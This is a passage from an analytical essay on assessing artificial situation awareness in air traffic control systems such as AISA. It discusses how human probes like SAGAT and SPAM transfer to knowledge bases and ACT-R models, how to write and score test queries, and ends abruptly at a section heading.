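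The inferential view suits machines well, but the VIStology report is not entirely consistent about them. Its diagram of situation awareness puts the awareness in a human brain and treats the computer as a source of input. The report also says that computer reasoning is purely syntactic: the engine matches strings against patterns. The report's formal theory does not cover what makes the string "Flight B" refer to an aircraft. In a working system, that connection would have to come from the radar feed and from what people and programs do with the output. If the feed stops, the engine can keep deriving consequences, but they will no longer be about the present traffic.

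### Five hard cases

The accounts give different verdicts on simple devices. The verdicts below are applications of the definitions, taking the cognitive tradition in its strict form.

| Case | Cognitive tradition | Distributed awareness | Inferential view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar screen | No | Holds a part while controllers use it | No, it derives nothing |
| Log file nobody reads | No | No, it plays no part in a task | No |
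| Thermostat | No | Holds a very small part | Barely, for one fact |
| Block's table | No | Holds a part if a team relies on it | No, it only retrieves |
| Rule system that raises alerts | No | Holds a part | Yes, within its rules |

A log file could contain the position of every aircraft, accurate to the second, so possessing information can't be enough for awareness. Stanton and colleagues define distributed awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which excludes the log file but includes the radar screen as soon as a controller looks at it. This definition suits the aim of tracing how information moves around a control room. It is much less useful for deciding whether a program has understood anything, since the screen would count just as well.

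A thermostat acts on its information without anyone asking, by comparing the temperature with a setting and switching the heating on. But in a burning house, it would register that the room was warm enough and turn the heating off. Its answer would be correct, but it has no way to connect that answer to the fire. It seems reasonable to say that awareness comes in degrees and is always awareness of something in particular, in which case the thermostat has about as little as anything could.

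SAWA is a more interesting example of a rule system. VIStology demonstrated it on military logistics. A unit has a supply line if a continuous path of roads under friendly control connects it to a supply station. The operator tells the program once to monitor supply lines for all friendly units. As units move and control of regions changes, the program works out which units still have a supply line and reports them. No sensor can measure a supply line directly, so this is the kind of inference the VIStology report requires.

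The evidence is thin, however. VIStology says that SAWA detected the relations correctly at each step, but the input was a series of snapshots written by hand, and the company reports no accuracy figures. The program also treated every conclusion as certain. A cognitive theorist might add that the operator supplied the goal, but this objection is weaker because employers also give controllers their goals, and nobody thinks that makes controllers less aware.

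### What to look for besides the answers

Each of the simple devices lacks something that the controller has, and the differences suggest three things to check.

The system should update its answers when the situation changes. If B gets a clearance to descend, the prediction of a conflict with A should disappear within seconds. Delay matters because, with AISA's longest gap between snapshots, the stored position of A or B could be off by 8 miles, which is more than the minimum horizontal separation.

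A system should also integrate facts, so that one change affects every answer that depends on it. VIStology discusses an army scenario in which a ground sensor reports three wheeled vehicles heading east at 25 kilometres an hour. If the bridge that the troops must hold is 50 kilometres to the west, the vehicles are moving away and hardly matter. If the sensor is on a narrow woodland trail and some civilians are still in the area, it has probably detected people on motorcycles. If the vehicles are heading towards the defended bridge and no civilians remain, they may be a serious threat. The scenario is an analyst's worked example that no program ran, but it would make a good test. A system that gave the same answer in all three cases would be repeating the sensor report without understanding what it meant.

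Finally, the system should use what it has worked out without waiting to be asked. Salmon describes an automated vehicle that had detected an obstacle ahead but did not tell the person supervising it before the collision. If asked whether there was an obstacle, the vehicle might well have answered correctly. Radišić and colleagues' proposal to run queries at short intervals would help, provided that a worrying result leads to an alert or some other action. A program that only saves the results to a file is little better than the unread log.

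No single check is enough. The thermostat updates and acts, and a planning tool can integrate yesterday's traffic perfectly. Block's table could include a column of alerts, so testers need to change individual facts and see which answers change with them. Researchers who look directly at how a system is built have drawn up longer lists of conditions. But when a system passes all three checks on traffic it has not met before, a working model explains its answers much better than storage does. It is then fair to say the system has artificial situation awareness, limited to the kinds of facts it can represent.

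### Awareness without a claim about experience

None of this shows whether the system has experiences, because updating, integration and use all concern what a system does with information. People who think the rule system has experiences and people who think it has none would expect the same answers, the same alerts and the same response to an edited flight level, so the checks can't show who is right.

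People rarely doubt that an air traffic controller who answers correctly is experiencing something. They know from their own case that following traffic on a screen involves experience, and they infer the same about her from both her answers and her similarity to them as a human being. A program that gives the same answers lacks most of that similarity.

Li and colleagues treat awareness in AI as a capacity that researchers can measure, and distinguish it from consciousness. They consider it difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove that a machine also has subjective experience. The National Academies likewise use "self-awareness" in AI to mean only that a system tracks its own performance and capabilities.

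Functionalists, who think the right organisation of information is enough for experience, would object that a test of organisation could in principle settle the question. But they would first need an agreed theory of which organisation is enough, and passing the checks for two crossing flights wouldn't provide one.

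## Which assumptions of human probes fail for a machine

A correct answer from an air traffic controller is informative because people can keep only a limited amount in mind, choose what to attend to and need time to look things up. Researchers who use SAGAT or SPAM can assume this of the people they test. An explicit knowledge base, such as AISA's graph of stored statements and rules, has different limits. It may return the same answer as a controller for different reasons, in which case the score doesn't measure the same thing.

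### Recording instead of remembering

A controller with fifteen aircraft in her sector cannot remember everything about all of them. If the screen goes blank and she still knows that flights A and B are both at flight level 350, she probably read both labels and judged that this pair mattered. AISA's graph stores the flight level of all fifteen aircraft in the same way, so its returning 350 for B is no evidence that the system had singled B out. The designers made the selection earlier, when they decided what kinds of fact the graph would hold. A researcher who wants to know whether a program can pick out what matters has to test that directly, for example by requesting the three aircraft that most need attention and comparing the list with an experienced controller's.

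A fact stays in a database until a program deletes or overwrites it. A SAGAT question therefore tests whether the system recorded the fact and how recent the record is. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute, a flight level recorded 30 seconds ago is wrong by 1,000 feet, which is the minimum vertical separation between aircraft.

Freezing the simulation can hide this fault. Suppose the graph runs 30 seconds behind the traffic, and the experimenter stops the traffic at 11:58 but leaves the database running. Half a minute later, the graph will have caught up with the frozen traffic. The experimenter should stop the traffic and the database at the same instant, and score the answers against the simulator's records instead of the radar data that went into the graph.

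### Blanking the display

In people, blanking has a large effect on some questions and almost none on others. Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 36 volunteers run a simulated water plant with 23 tanks. The volunteers had to pump water through chains of tanks before a series of deadlines, with no more than five pumps running at once. They played 18 times over three days, and each game stopped twice for questions. For 17 of them the display went blank during the questions, while the other 19 could still see it. Their average scores were:

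| Level | Display blank | Display visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 33% | 43% |
| Projection | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the screen helped people a lot with questions such as which tanks held water, but hardly helped them predict how much water they would fail to deliver, presumably because no display showed the answer. A test of visual working memory predicted people's scores only in the group with the blank display. This is weak evidence that blanking turns SAGAT into a memory test, contrary to the meta-analysis that found no such relationship. It is weak because a direct test of whether the relationship differed between the groups was not significant. The relationship also faded as people gained practice.

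A database's closest equivalent to a display is its incoming data feed. If an experimenter cuts the feed to AISA's graph at the moment of the freeze, every stored answer stays the same, because the graph already holds a copy of the data. A system that keeps no copy and fetches each value from the radar on request would fail the same test completely. Blanking therefore shows where a system keeps its data rather than how good its memory is. That is useful to an engineer who worries about radar failures, but it has little to do with understanding the traffic.

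It is also unclear which part of a machine counts as its memory and which as its display. A controller's memory is in her head, separate from the screen in front of her. With AISA, a tester could treat the graph as the system's memory, in which case blanking the display makes no difference because the system still has the graph. The tester could also treat the reasoning engine as the system and the graph as the display it reads, but then blanking the graph leaves nothing to test.

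Cutting the feed while the traffic continues would be a more informative test. A program that only stores positions would soon be wrong about every aircraft, while one that predicts trajectories could stay roughly right for several minutes.

### Response time

SPAM treats a quick answer as a sign that the controller had the information in mind or knew where to look. Controllers also see response time as an indicator of awareness, according to *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*.

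A database's response time depends on the processor, the amount of data, the other jobs running and the way the programmer organised the search. Moving the same graph to a faster computer would cut the delay without adding a single fact about the traffic. Suppose a query checks every pair of flights for a crossing. With *n* flights, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 45 for 10 flights and 780 for 40. The bigger sector needs about 17 times as many checks. If the programmer adds an index that lists flights by the points they pass over, the engine can skip most of these checks, and the answer comes back sooner with exactly the same content. Latency has become a measure of computation.

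Response time still matters for safety because answers have a deadline. A warning that flights A and B will be too close in 4.9 minutes is useless if it takes six minutes to compute. SPAM separately measures how long the controller takes to pick up the phone, and this measure applies better to a machine. The machine's equivalent is the time a query waits behind other jobs. In both cases, a long wait is a sign of heavy load.

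### When the question produces the knowledge

Questions can change what people attend to. Kim and Myung (2016), in *A Predictive Model of Situation Awareness with ACT-R*, had 15 novices guide seven aircraft to land at two simulated airports. They gave each person only one run because people who already knew the questions tended to work towards answering them instead of managing the traffic. Gonzalez and Wimisberg suspect that their own questions drew people's attention to things they should have been watching.

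A simple lookup doesn't have this effect on a database. An experimenter could query AISA's graph a thousand times about one moment without making the answers worse. But a question can have an effect when the system has to derive the answer. Some reasoning engines apply their rules as soon as new facts arrive and store the conclusions. Others search for the relevant facts and rules only when they receive a question. Prolog, one of the languages in which AISA's researchers wrote their rules, normally works the second way, although a program can also run Prolog rules in advance and save the results.

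Suppose an engine makes inferences only when it is asked a question, and a tester asks which flight crosses A's route at the same level. The engine applies the crossing rule and correctly returns flight B. The question was meant to detect whether the system had already made this inference, but it triggered the inference instead. Before the question, the system contained no statement that A and B cross, so no alert could have depended on one.

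A tester can check for this by copying the database at 11:58 and putting the question to two identical copies, one with its rules switched off:

| Rules off | Rules on | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight B | Flight B | The conclusion was in the store before anyone asked |
| No answer | Flight B | The system could derive the conclusion but had not done so |
| No answer | No answer | The system lacks a rule or a fact that it needs |

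A controller might remember two aircraft's flight levels when the screen goes blank, but realise that their routes cross only when she hears the question. SAGAT would still give her full credit for comprehension. A machine is easier to test in this respect because testers can rerun it with its reasoning switched off, which they can't do with a person.

The result also depends on how the system normally runs. If a program runs the crossing query on its own every few seconds, as Radišić and colleagues propose, it makes the inference whether or not a tester asks.

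### Who interprets the question

A controller asked "Which flight is going to be a problem for A?" has to work out what counts as a problem. She knows that the question is about separation, that a crossing in two hours doesn't matter and that a clearance to descend may remove the danger. A database needs all of this in the query or in its stored definitions. If the query includes the distance formula, the 5-mile minimum and a limit of ten minutes, the database only has to supply positions and speeds. The answer looks like projection even though the person who wrote the query did most of the reasoning.

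In *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a tool for predicting, before user testing, how well a screen design would support awareness. The tool generated a simulated user from a goal-directed task analysis and a description of the screens. A human can read a task analysis and understand it, but the simulated user also needed definitions of roads, terrain, vehicles, threats and fuel. It even needed a definition of "best path" in terms of distance, threats and road conditions.

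A fair test records both the query and the answer. A system that applies its own definition of a conflict when the query only names flight A should get more credit than one that needs the definition in every query.

### Eighteen questions or three

Researchers ask people a sample of questions and generalise from the score. Smith and colleagues, for example, drew 18 questions from a bank of 91. This works reasonably well because a person who knows one aircraft's height may still have missed another's, so each question adds information.

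A database's errors come in blocks. If the graph has a relation for flight level and a complete feed, it can answer the question for every flight. If the designers left out agreements between neighbouring control units, it will fail every question about them. Survey statisticians have a formula for samples of this kind. When *n* questions fall into groups of *m*, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, the sample is worth only

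$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 18 questions in three groups of six, and answers that are always all right or all wrong within a group, this gives 18/6 = 3. Six correct flight levels are hardly better evidence than one, and a tester would learn more from six different kinds of question.

If a machine stores its picture of the situation explicitly, an evaluator could also read all of it instead of sampling it with questions. Austel, Weber and Osterloh claim in *SAE level 3 Autonomous driving in urban setting using cognitive architecture* that the program they use to simulate drivers allows "perfect assessment" of situation awareness at any moment, because it is not a black box. This is plausible for what the program contains at that moment, but reading the contents doesn't show whether they are true, or what the program's rules would produce in untested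 traffic.

### The link to performance

People's probe scores predict their performance to some extent, presumably because people use much the same knowledge to answer questions and make decisions. In a machine, a programmer can separate these tasks completely, so that one part of the software answers questions and another gives instructions to aircraft.

A program can also match people's results for different reasons. In the study by Austel and colleagues, an automated car stops behind an obstacle and asks the driver to press a button when the gap in oncoming traffic is large enough. As the obstacle grew from 11 to 28 metres, the error rate of 22 human drivers rose from almost zero to as much as 35%. A program simulating the driver made the same errors. People may have misjudged the obstacle's length, but the program went wrong because of how it calculated the time needed and because large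 gaps were hard to find. Telling drivers the obstacle's length might therefore help people but not the program.

### A model with human limits

Human probes make most sense for a program designed to copy human limits. One such program is ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, or general simulation of the mind, to which researchers add knowledge of a particular task. It stores facts as small units called chunks and skills as if-then rules. *Modelling Level 1 Situation Awareness in Driving* (Rehman, 2020) uses a version in which applying a rule takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time and shifting visual attention takes 85.

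ACT-R also forgets. The strength *B* of a chunk depends on how often and how recently the model has used it, and the probability of recall depends on *B*. With Rehman's settings, and ignoring other influences on a chunk's strength, the equations are

$$B=\ln\sum_{k=1}^{n}t_k^{-0.5}\qquad\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(B+1.5)/0.4}}$$

where $t_k$ is the number of seconds since the *k*th use. If the model read B's flight level once, 10 seconds ago, it has a 71% chance of recalling it. After a minute without another look, the chance is 20%. If it looked both a minute ago and 10 seconds ago, the chance is 85%. Blanking the display is a real test for such a model, because what it can still report depends on where it looked and when.

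In *Situation Awareness of Commanders*, Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez used ACT-R to simulate an army commander in a computerised battle. Other programs played the commander's staff, including three that reported on enemy troops. The model compared their reports with stored patterns of how enemy forces arrange themselves, and could then infer the positions of units that nobody had reported.

A separate program, inspired by one of Endsley's tools, put eight SAGAT questions to the model. The questions covered perception and comprehension but not projection. Topics included the locations of friendly and enemy forces, the units each side had lost and the pattern the enemy was following. The model scored 7 out of 8 when each intelligence report had a 35% chance of an omission, and 5.8 when the chance was 80% and the reports were also less accurate.

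The drop is in the expected direction, but it is hard to interpret. The reporting programs also stood at different places on the map in the second run. Four of the eight questions were about the commander's own forces, and a different program supplied that information. If the model got those four right both times, its score on the enemy questions fell from 3 out of 4 to 1.8, a much steeper decline than in the total score. A plain database would also have done worse with worse reports, so the result doesn't depend on the human limits that make ACT-R interesting. The model could also consult detailed maps and lists of units outside its simulated memory, and Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez don't say whether it lost access to them during the questions.

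They also made no comparison with people. Gonzalez and colleagues, who include Mica Endsley, later wrote that they chose SAGAT because researchers had validated it on people in many fields, and that using it on the model had worked. But they acknowledged that the model still needed checking against human SAGAT scores, and that realistic human data were hard to get. So this work shows that SAGAT can be given to a cognitive model, but not whether the model's awareness resembles a commander's.

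### Comparing a model with drivers

Rehman, working with a different group, did make the comparison, but only for perception. He connected an extended version of ACT-R to a driving simulator and had 14 people drive the same road. At each stop, the person or the model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether there had just been a sign for a 70 km/h speed limit. The model divided its attention among the road, the roadside, the mirrors and the speedometer using weights that Rehman set in advance by rating the importance of each.

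People answered 95% of questions about the road ahead correctly in light traffic and 90% in heavy traffic. On questions about the roadside, mirrors and speedometer, they scored 70% and 49%. The model's averages were within about 5% of theirs, in relative terms. In a second experiment, its braking times differed from people's by about 9%, so time in the model has some connection with human time, although that experiment tested braking, not answering questions.

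Unlike a SAGAT score alone, the model also shows why an answer is wrong. All its errors during the stops occurred because it had not looked at the object. When the questions came after the drive and were about billboards along the road, about 95% of its errors were memory failures. If people work the same way, SAGAT questions asked immediately after a freeze mostly test attention.

Rehman then tried to reproduce an earlier experiment by Ma and Kaber on cruise control and phone use. He reports an average error of 5.6%, but the model exaggerated the effect of the phone about threefold. Using a phone lowered people's perception scores from 75% to 69%, while the model's fell from 81% to 61% (averaging over driving with and without cruise control). Cruise control raised scores by about 10 points in both people and the model. Ma and Kaber had not published the exact position of every sign and vehicle,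 so Rehman reused his own road, which may explain part of the difference in the phone's effect. He advises against using such simulations in place of experiments with people.

Two other studies provide less direct support. Kim and Myung used ACT-R's theory to predict their novices' SAGAT scores at all three levels, and each prediction accounted for between 71% and 78% of the variation among the 11 people used to fit it. But they calculated the predictions from videos of what the same people looked at and compared, so no model answered any questions. *A Preliminary Model of Situation Awareness in a Cognitive Architecture* (Khosroshahi and Salvucci, 2016) reports that an ACT-R model of memory for object locations accounts for human behaviour in two experiments, one of which used labels similar to aircraft call signs.

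### What each method still measures

The table sets out what the main parts of SAGAT and SPAM measure in the two kinds of system.

| Part of the method | Explicit knowledge base | Cognitive model such as ACT-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAT: accuracy against ground truth | Whether the records are correct and fresh | Whether the simulated person noticed, remembered and understood |
| SAGAT: blank display | Which data the system stores itself | Simulated memory, provided the model cannot consult outside records |
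| SPAM: delay before taking the question | Load on the computer | Simulated workload, if the model keeps doing its task |
| SPAM: delay before answering | Computing time | Simulated thinking and searching time |

For a system like AISA, it is worth keeping SAGAT's practice of drawing questions from a task analysis and scoring the answers against an independent record of the traffic. The tester can drop the requirement to answer from memory, but should add a check on whether each answer was already in the system before the question was asked. SPAM's response times make sense as a measure of awareness only when the program's clock is meant to model how long people take to think.

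## Turning a human question into a machine query

Suppose an air traffic control simulator stops at noon with three aircraft in the sector. Flight A is passing flight level 340 and climbing at 1,000 feet a minute to its cleared level, 360. Flight B is level at 360 and will pass 4 nautical miles from A in three minutes. Flight C is far from the other two and level at 330, although the controller has cleared it down to 320. The usual separation minima of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically apply.

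An experimenter could ask the planning controller four questions about this traffic. What is A's flight level? Which aircraft is not following its clearance? Which pair will lose separation within the next five minutes? And which aircraft has the executive controller, who is sitting next to her, overlooked? To put the same questions to a knowledge base, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Take the questions from a task analysis, before looking at the database schema.
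2. Work out the correct answers from a separate record of the traffic.
3. Write each query before seeing the test data.
4. Run the queries on a frozen snapshot.
5. Count misses (failing to report something that is the case) separately from false alarms (reporting something that is not).
6. Record how the system obtained each answer.

### Starting from the job

A tester who starts from the schema will find fields for flight level and cleared level, and will probably write questions that can be answered from those fields. Endsley and Rodgers kept their 1994 analysis of en-route control "as technology-free as possible", listing what controllers would ideally like to know even if the equipment of the day could not supply it. For clearances, the list includes whether the right aircraft received the instruction and whether the pilot read it back correctly. Flight C may still be at 330 because its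 crew never heard the instruction to descend, but a tester working from a schema with no readback field would have no prompt to ask about it.

Their list leaves out static knowledge, such as rules and procedures, because they were interested in what changes from minute to minute. A program needs the static knowledge too, so the tester should make a second list containing the separation minima, the tolerances and a definition of "following a clearance".

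Human versions of the first three questions already exist. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, showed 20 controllers from Atlanta re-creations of real incidents in which aircraft had come too close. They paused each replay and blanked the screen twice, two minutes before the loss of separation and when it occurred. The controllers then marked every aircraft they knew of on an empty map of the sector and gave its altitude. They also named the pairs that had lost separation, or would lose it "if they stayed on their current (assigned) courses".

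A person can skim over that parenthesis, but whoever writes the query must choose between the current and assigned courses. C's current course keeps it at 330, while its assigned course takes it down to 320. If there were a fourth aircraft at 320 just below C, the two readings would give different answers. In the example, "will lose separation" means will lose it if nobody gives a new instruction, each aircraft carries on as it is, and A stops climbing at 360.

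### Working out the correct answers

The simulator's records answer the first two questions directly: A is at 340, and C is not following its clearance. The third takes some calculation. Suppose that A and B are both flying at 480 knots and their tracks are at right angles. They then approach each other at $8\sqrt{2}$, or about 11.3, miles a minute, and their horizontal distance after *t* minutes is

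$$d(t)=\sqrt{4^2+128\,(t-3)^2}$$

This distance is below 5 miles from about 16 seconds before the closest point until 16 seconds after it. A comes within 1,000 feet of B's level after one minute and reaches it after two. So the aircraft lose separation from about 2 minutes 44 seconds to 3 minutes 16 seconds after noon. A program that checks predicted positions only once a minute could miss a loss this short if it fell between two checks.

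Schrefl and colleagues took most of AISA's data from the simulator's logs, so comparing a stored flight level with those logs would mostly test whether the file format conversion had worked. To test perception, the tester should feed the graph simulated radar data, including delays and errors, and use the logs only for scoring.

The answer to the fourth question depends on what the executive controller knows, so no log contains it. The tester has to ask her, for example by having her fill in the empty map. If she leaves C off the map, or doesn't know that C should be descending, she has probably overlooked it. But she may instead have chosen to give C less attention. Endsley and Rodgers concluded that controllers under high workload appeared to neglect some aircraft to keep track of more important information.

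### Writing the queries

In plain language, the four queries might look like this:

| Query | Correct answer | Kind of answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return A's flight level at 12:00:00 | 340 | Stored |
| Return every flight that is more than 200 feet from its cleared level and not moving towards it | C | Derived by rule |
| Return every pair that will be less than 5 miles and less than 1,000 feet apart at the same moment before 12:05:00 | A and B | Predicted by a learned module |
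| Return every flight that needs action without the executive controller realising it | C, if she has not noticed | Not represented |

The obvious way to write the second query is to look for flights whose level differs from their cleared level. That returns C, but also A, which is doing exactly what the controller told it to do. The query has to take vertical movement into account. If *l* is the current level in feet, *c* the cleared level and *v* the rate of climb (negative in a descent), a flight is not following its clearance when

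$$|c-l|>200\quad\text{and}\quad v\,(c-l)\le 0$$

For A, $c-l$ is 2,000 and $v$ is 1,000, so the product is positive and the query leaves A out. C is not moving, so its product is zero and the query returns it. A real query would also allow time for a crew to respond to a new clearance.

*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) gives AISA's three conditions for an aircraft climbing towards its cleared level: its level differs from the cleared one, it is higher than before, and its rate of climb is not zero. Taken literally, these conditions also fit an aircraft climbing *away* from a lower cleared level, which is a serious kind of non-compliance. The program may well handle this case, but a tester should include one such aircraft to check.

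Units can also complicate a query. Controllers give speed clearances as Mach numbers, or fractions of the speed of sound, while AISA's graph holds speeds in knots. The conversion depends on air temperature. At 35,000 feet, Mach 0.80 is about 461 knots in standard conditions and about 472 knots if the air is 10°C warmer, so Samardžić and colleagues added a tolerance to their speed check.

Testers should settle such details on other recordings before they see the test data, or they may adjust a query until it gives the answer they want. In *SEM2 Suite*, Salfinger, Neidhart and colleagues describe a rule for road traffic, "An accident causes a traffic jam", that returned fewer cases than an expert would expect. The expert's idea of how jams develop did not fully match the data, and the researchers had to revise the definition several times. Such revision is a normal part of development, but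 if they had done it on the data used for the final score, the score would have been little evidence of how the rule would perform on new traffic.

### How the system obtained the answer

The queries are easy to run on one of AISA's snapshots, but the tester also has to save the preceding snapshot because the climbing rule compares an aircraft's level with its previous one. Schrefl and colleagues needed a median of 11.7 seconds to process a snapshot on a laptop. This delay doesn't change the answers in a frozen test, but in live traffic aircraft A would climb almost 200 feet in that time.

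A's flight level is a **stored** answer, because it was in the graph before the query ran. The answer that C is not following its clearance is **derived by rule** from C's level, cleared level and rate of climb. These kinds of answer do not correspond exactly to Endsley's three levels. For example, the program can also derive by rule that A will reach 360 in two minutes, which is a projection. AISA uses this method to check whether an aircraft will be at the right level when it leaves the sector. To reach 360 in three minutes, A would need to climb at 667 feet a minute, and it is already climbing faster than that.

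The conflict between A and B is **predicted by a learned module**. In AISA, the module estimates how close each pair of aircraft will come and when. The graph system then filters out pairs of no interest, such as one that will pass 25 miles apart. This last step is a rule, but the answer should still count as predicted because it can only be as good as the estimate.

That estimate also depends on its inputs. Samardžić and colleagues list each aircraft's position, heading, altitude, speed and vertical rate, but not its cleared level. A program that simply extended A's climb would put it at flight level 370 in three minutes, 1,000 feet above B. If it checked the vertical distance only at the closest point, it would find no conflict. A module trained on past traffic may have learned where aircraft usually level off, but it would still have to guess that A will stop at 360.

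An answer can be **not represented** because nobody has encoded the fact or because it is in another computer. For example, AISA could not check whether the controller had marked a flight as hers on its screen label, because the two systems were not connected. It is harder to supply what the controller has overlooked, because no computer has that information.

AISA's successor, AWARE, aims to get closer to that fourth answer. According to CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*, a progress report on the European Union's research website, the project is adding eye tracking and records of how controllers use their workstations. DKE's *AWARE*, a project page from the data and knowledge engineering institute in Linz, says the system will compare the controller's attention with the tasks it identifies as necessary.

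With such data, the fourth query could become "Return every flight that has been off its clearance for 30 seconds without the controller looking at it or correcting it", which the system could answer by rule. Samardžić and colleagues similarly counted a loss of awareness if a controller had not corrected non-compliance after 30 seconds. But a controller who is busy keeping A and B apart might sensibly leave C until later, since it is not close to other aircraft. She may also have looked at C without noticing anything wrong. The new query would be useful for alerts, but the tester should say that it is a stand-in for the original question.

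### A late report and a wrong prediction

Suppose that A left flight level 330 at 11:59 and the system's last radar report on it came ten seconds before that. Because the next report is late, the graph still shows A level at 330 at noon, which causes three errors. The first query returns 330 instead of 340. The second falsely returns A as well as C, because A seems to be ignoring its clearance to climb. The conflict module receives data showing A level 3,000 feet below B, so it misses the conflict.

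Old data also undermine the separation minima. IFATCA's *ATS 3.8 Radar Monitoring* (2026), a paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, explains that accurate, real-time display of positions allows smaller minima. So the system should return the time of a report along with the value, and treat A's level as unknown once the report is older than some limit. "How old is A's flight level?" would be a fair probe, because the 1994 task analysis includes confidence in the accuracy of altitudes among the things a controller needs for comprehension.

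Now suppose the radar data are current but the module predicts that A and B will pass at 6 miles instead of 4. The query returns no pair, which is a miss. A prediction of 2 miles would have been just as far off, but the query would have returned the right pair. The tester should therefore record the predicted distance as well as the final answer.

Raising the cutoff would catch more conflicts but also cause more false alerts. Suppose the module's estimates are normally distributed around the true distance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 miles. With a cutoff of 5 miles, the system would miss a pair that will pass 4 miles apart about 25% of the time. A cutoff of 7 miles would reduce this to about 2%, but a pair that will pass a safe 8 miles apart would then trigger an alert about 25% of the time instead of 2%.

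Misses and false alarms need separate counts because a program can have high accuracy even if it misses every conflict. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs. If only one pair is in conflict, a program that never reports a conflict is right about the other 189, so its accuracy is 99.5%.

### When a fact is missing

Suppose instead that the controller cleared C to 320 by radio and nobody entered the new level in the computer. The graph then contains C's flight level but no cleared level. Without both values, the rule derives nothing about C, and the second query returns an empty list.

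Under a **closed-world** reading, anything the system can neither find nor derive is false. The empty list then means that every aircraft is following its clearance, which is wrong. Under an **open-world** reading, a missing statement means only that the system has no information, so the correct answer is that the graph doesn't show whether C is following its clearance.

A single system can mix the two readings. RDF, AISA's graph format, follows the open-world reading, so the absence of a clearance from the graph does not mean there was none. But Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. In SPARQL, AISA's query language, a test for a missing statement checks only whether it is absent from the data. Someone writing a query can therefore treat missing information as a "no" without noticing.

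The wording can produce a correct answer by accident. "Return every flight that the system cannot show to be following its clearance" would return C, but only because an entry is missing. If the missing entry had been B's clearance, the same query would have returned B, even though B has followed its clearance. A record of how the system reached its answer shows when the answer depends on a missing entry.

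Neither reading suits every kind of fact. The list of airliners in a sector is usually complete, so if flight D isn't on it, we can reasonably conclude that D isn't there. Spoken instructions are much less likely to be complete. *Hastily formed knowledge networks and distributed situation awareness for collaborative robotics* (Doherty, Berger and colleagues, 2021) describes rescue robots and people sharing knowledge graphs that both can query. It lists queries that return only some of the data, or none, among the difficulties, along with unreliable communication and robots that are out of range. If a drone has reported no casualties in a street, it may not have been there.

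Designers should therefore state which relations the store covers completely, and testers should count "unknown" separately from "no". Neither answer identifies C, but a controller who sees "unknown" next to C has a reason to check it, whereas one who sees that all flights are following their clearances does not.

### Controls against lookup

A program could get the first three answers right because somebody prepared it for this very snapshot. Altering one fact at a time makes that less likely to work:

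| Change to the snapshot | A's level | Not following clearance | Pair that will lose separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 340 | C | A and B |
| A's cleared level becomes 350 | 340 | C | None |
| C's cleared level becomes 330 | 340 | None | A and B |
| A stops climbing at 340 | 340 | A and C | None |

The answers that should stay the same matter as much as those that should change. If lowering A's clearance to 350 also removes C from the list, something is wrong with the rules. A tester can require all four versions to be right before giving any credit. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether A and B will lose separation, this reduces the chance of guessing correctly from one in two to one in sixteen. Replacing all the callsigns is another easy check, because the answers should be the same aircraft under their new names.

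Some questions should need several facts. The answer to "When will A reach B's level?" depends on A's level, A's rate of climb and B's level. Suppose the answer is two minutes. The tester can delete each fact in turn and run the query again. If the program still returns two minutes without B's level, it is getting the answer from somewhere else, perhaps a saved result.

Paraphrases test whether an answer depends on the wording. Two formal queries with the same meaning should return the same result, but in AISA they may not, because it names each conflict pair by joining two callsigns. A query for the exact name "A_B" would find the pair, but one for "B_A" might not. If the system accepts questions in English, paraphrases mostly test the part that translates them into queries. Questions that sound alike but differ in meaning are also useful. For example, "Which aircraft are not at their cleared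 level?" should return A and C, while "Which aircraft are not following their clearance?" should return only C.

Finally, the test should include some questions that the system can't answer from the information it has, such as whether B's captain is about to request a lower level. The correct response to these is "unknown". A program that answers them anyway is probably guessing on other questions too, so its correct answers deserve less trust.

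### Questions generated from an ontology

Writing all these variants by hand is slow, but a program can generate them with the help of an ontology, the formal vocabulary of classes and relations in a knowledge base. The program can fill a template such as "What is the [relation] of [flight]?" with every combination, so 20 flights and 40 relations give 800 questions almost instantly. It can produce the altered versions in the same way.

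Researchers have also generated questions automatically for a program to ask people. *A Situation Awareness Question Generator to determine a crisis situation* describes a system that finds out what is happening in an emergency by sending questions to ordinary people's mobile phones. The researchers compared three ontologies and found that the most suitable was the one with basic-level categories, the everyday ones people think of first ("car" rather than "vehicle" or "hatchback"). In *Using an ontology to automatically generate questions for the determination of situations*, people with no previous experience could characterise hectic situations fairly quickly and reliably. This suggests that people can understand and use such questions, but not that the questions would fairly test the knowledge base they came from.

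A generator can only produce questions about what the ontology contains. For the three aircraft, it would produce many questions about levels, clearances and predicted distances, but none about whether C's crew read back the instruction to descend or whether the controller had overlooked C, unless somebody had already added those relations. A system could therefore answer every generated question correctly without having any information about either.

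More work on the ontology helps but cannot remove the problem. Salfinger and colleagues, drawing on their experience with road traffic, call it completely unrealistic to expect anyone to specify every situation of interest in advance. They also note that highly skilled experts find it harder than novices to put what they know into words, so the missing questions may be about what the best controllers rely on.

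It makes sense for people who have not seen the ontology to choose the topics from the task analysis, and for the generator then to produce many versions of each question it can express. Topics it cannot express should stay in the test, marked "not represented". If the tester drops the question about the overlooked aircraft because no query can answer it, the score rises from three out of four to three out of three, although the system has not improved.

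## What the air traffic control experiments found

The AISA researchers compared their system with licensed air traffic controllers in two ways before the project ended in November 2022. In one comparison, they asked controllers questions about the traffic and compared their answers with the machine's. In the other, they recorded whether controllers acted in time and whether the software produced the right message for the same traffic, without asking any questions. The machine scored perfectly on four of five measures in the comparison without questions, but the scoring rules account for much of that success.

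### What the prototype did

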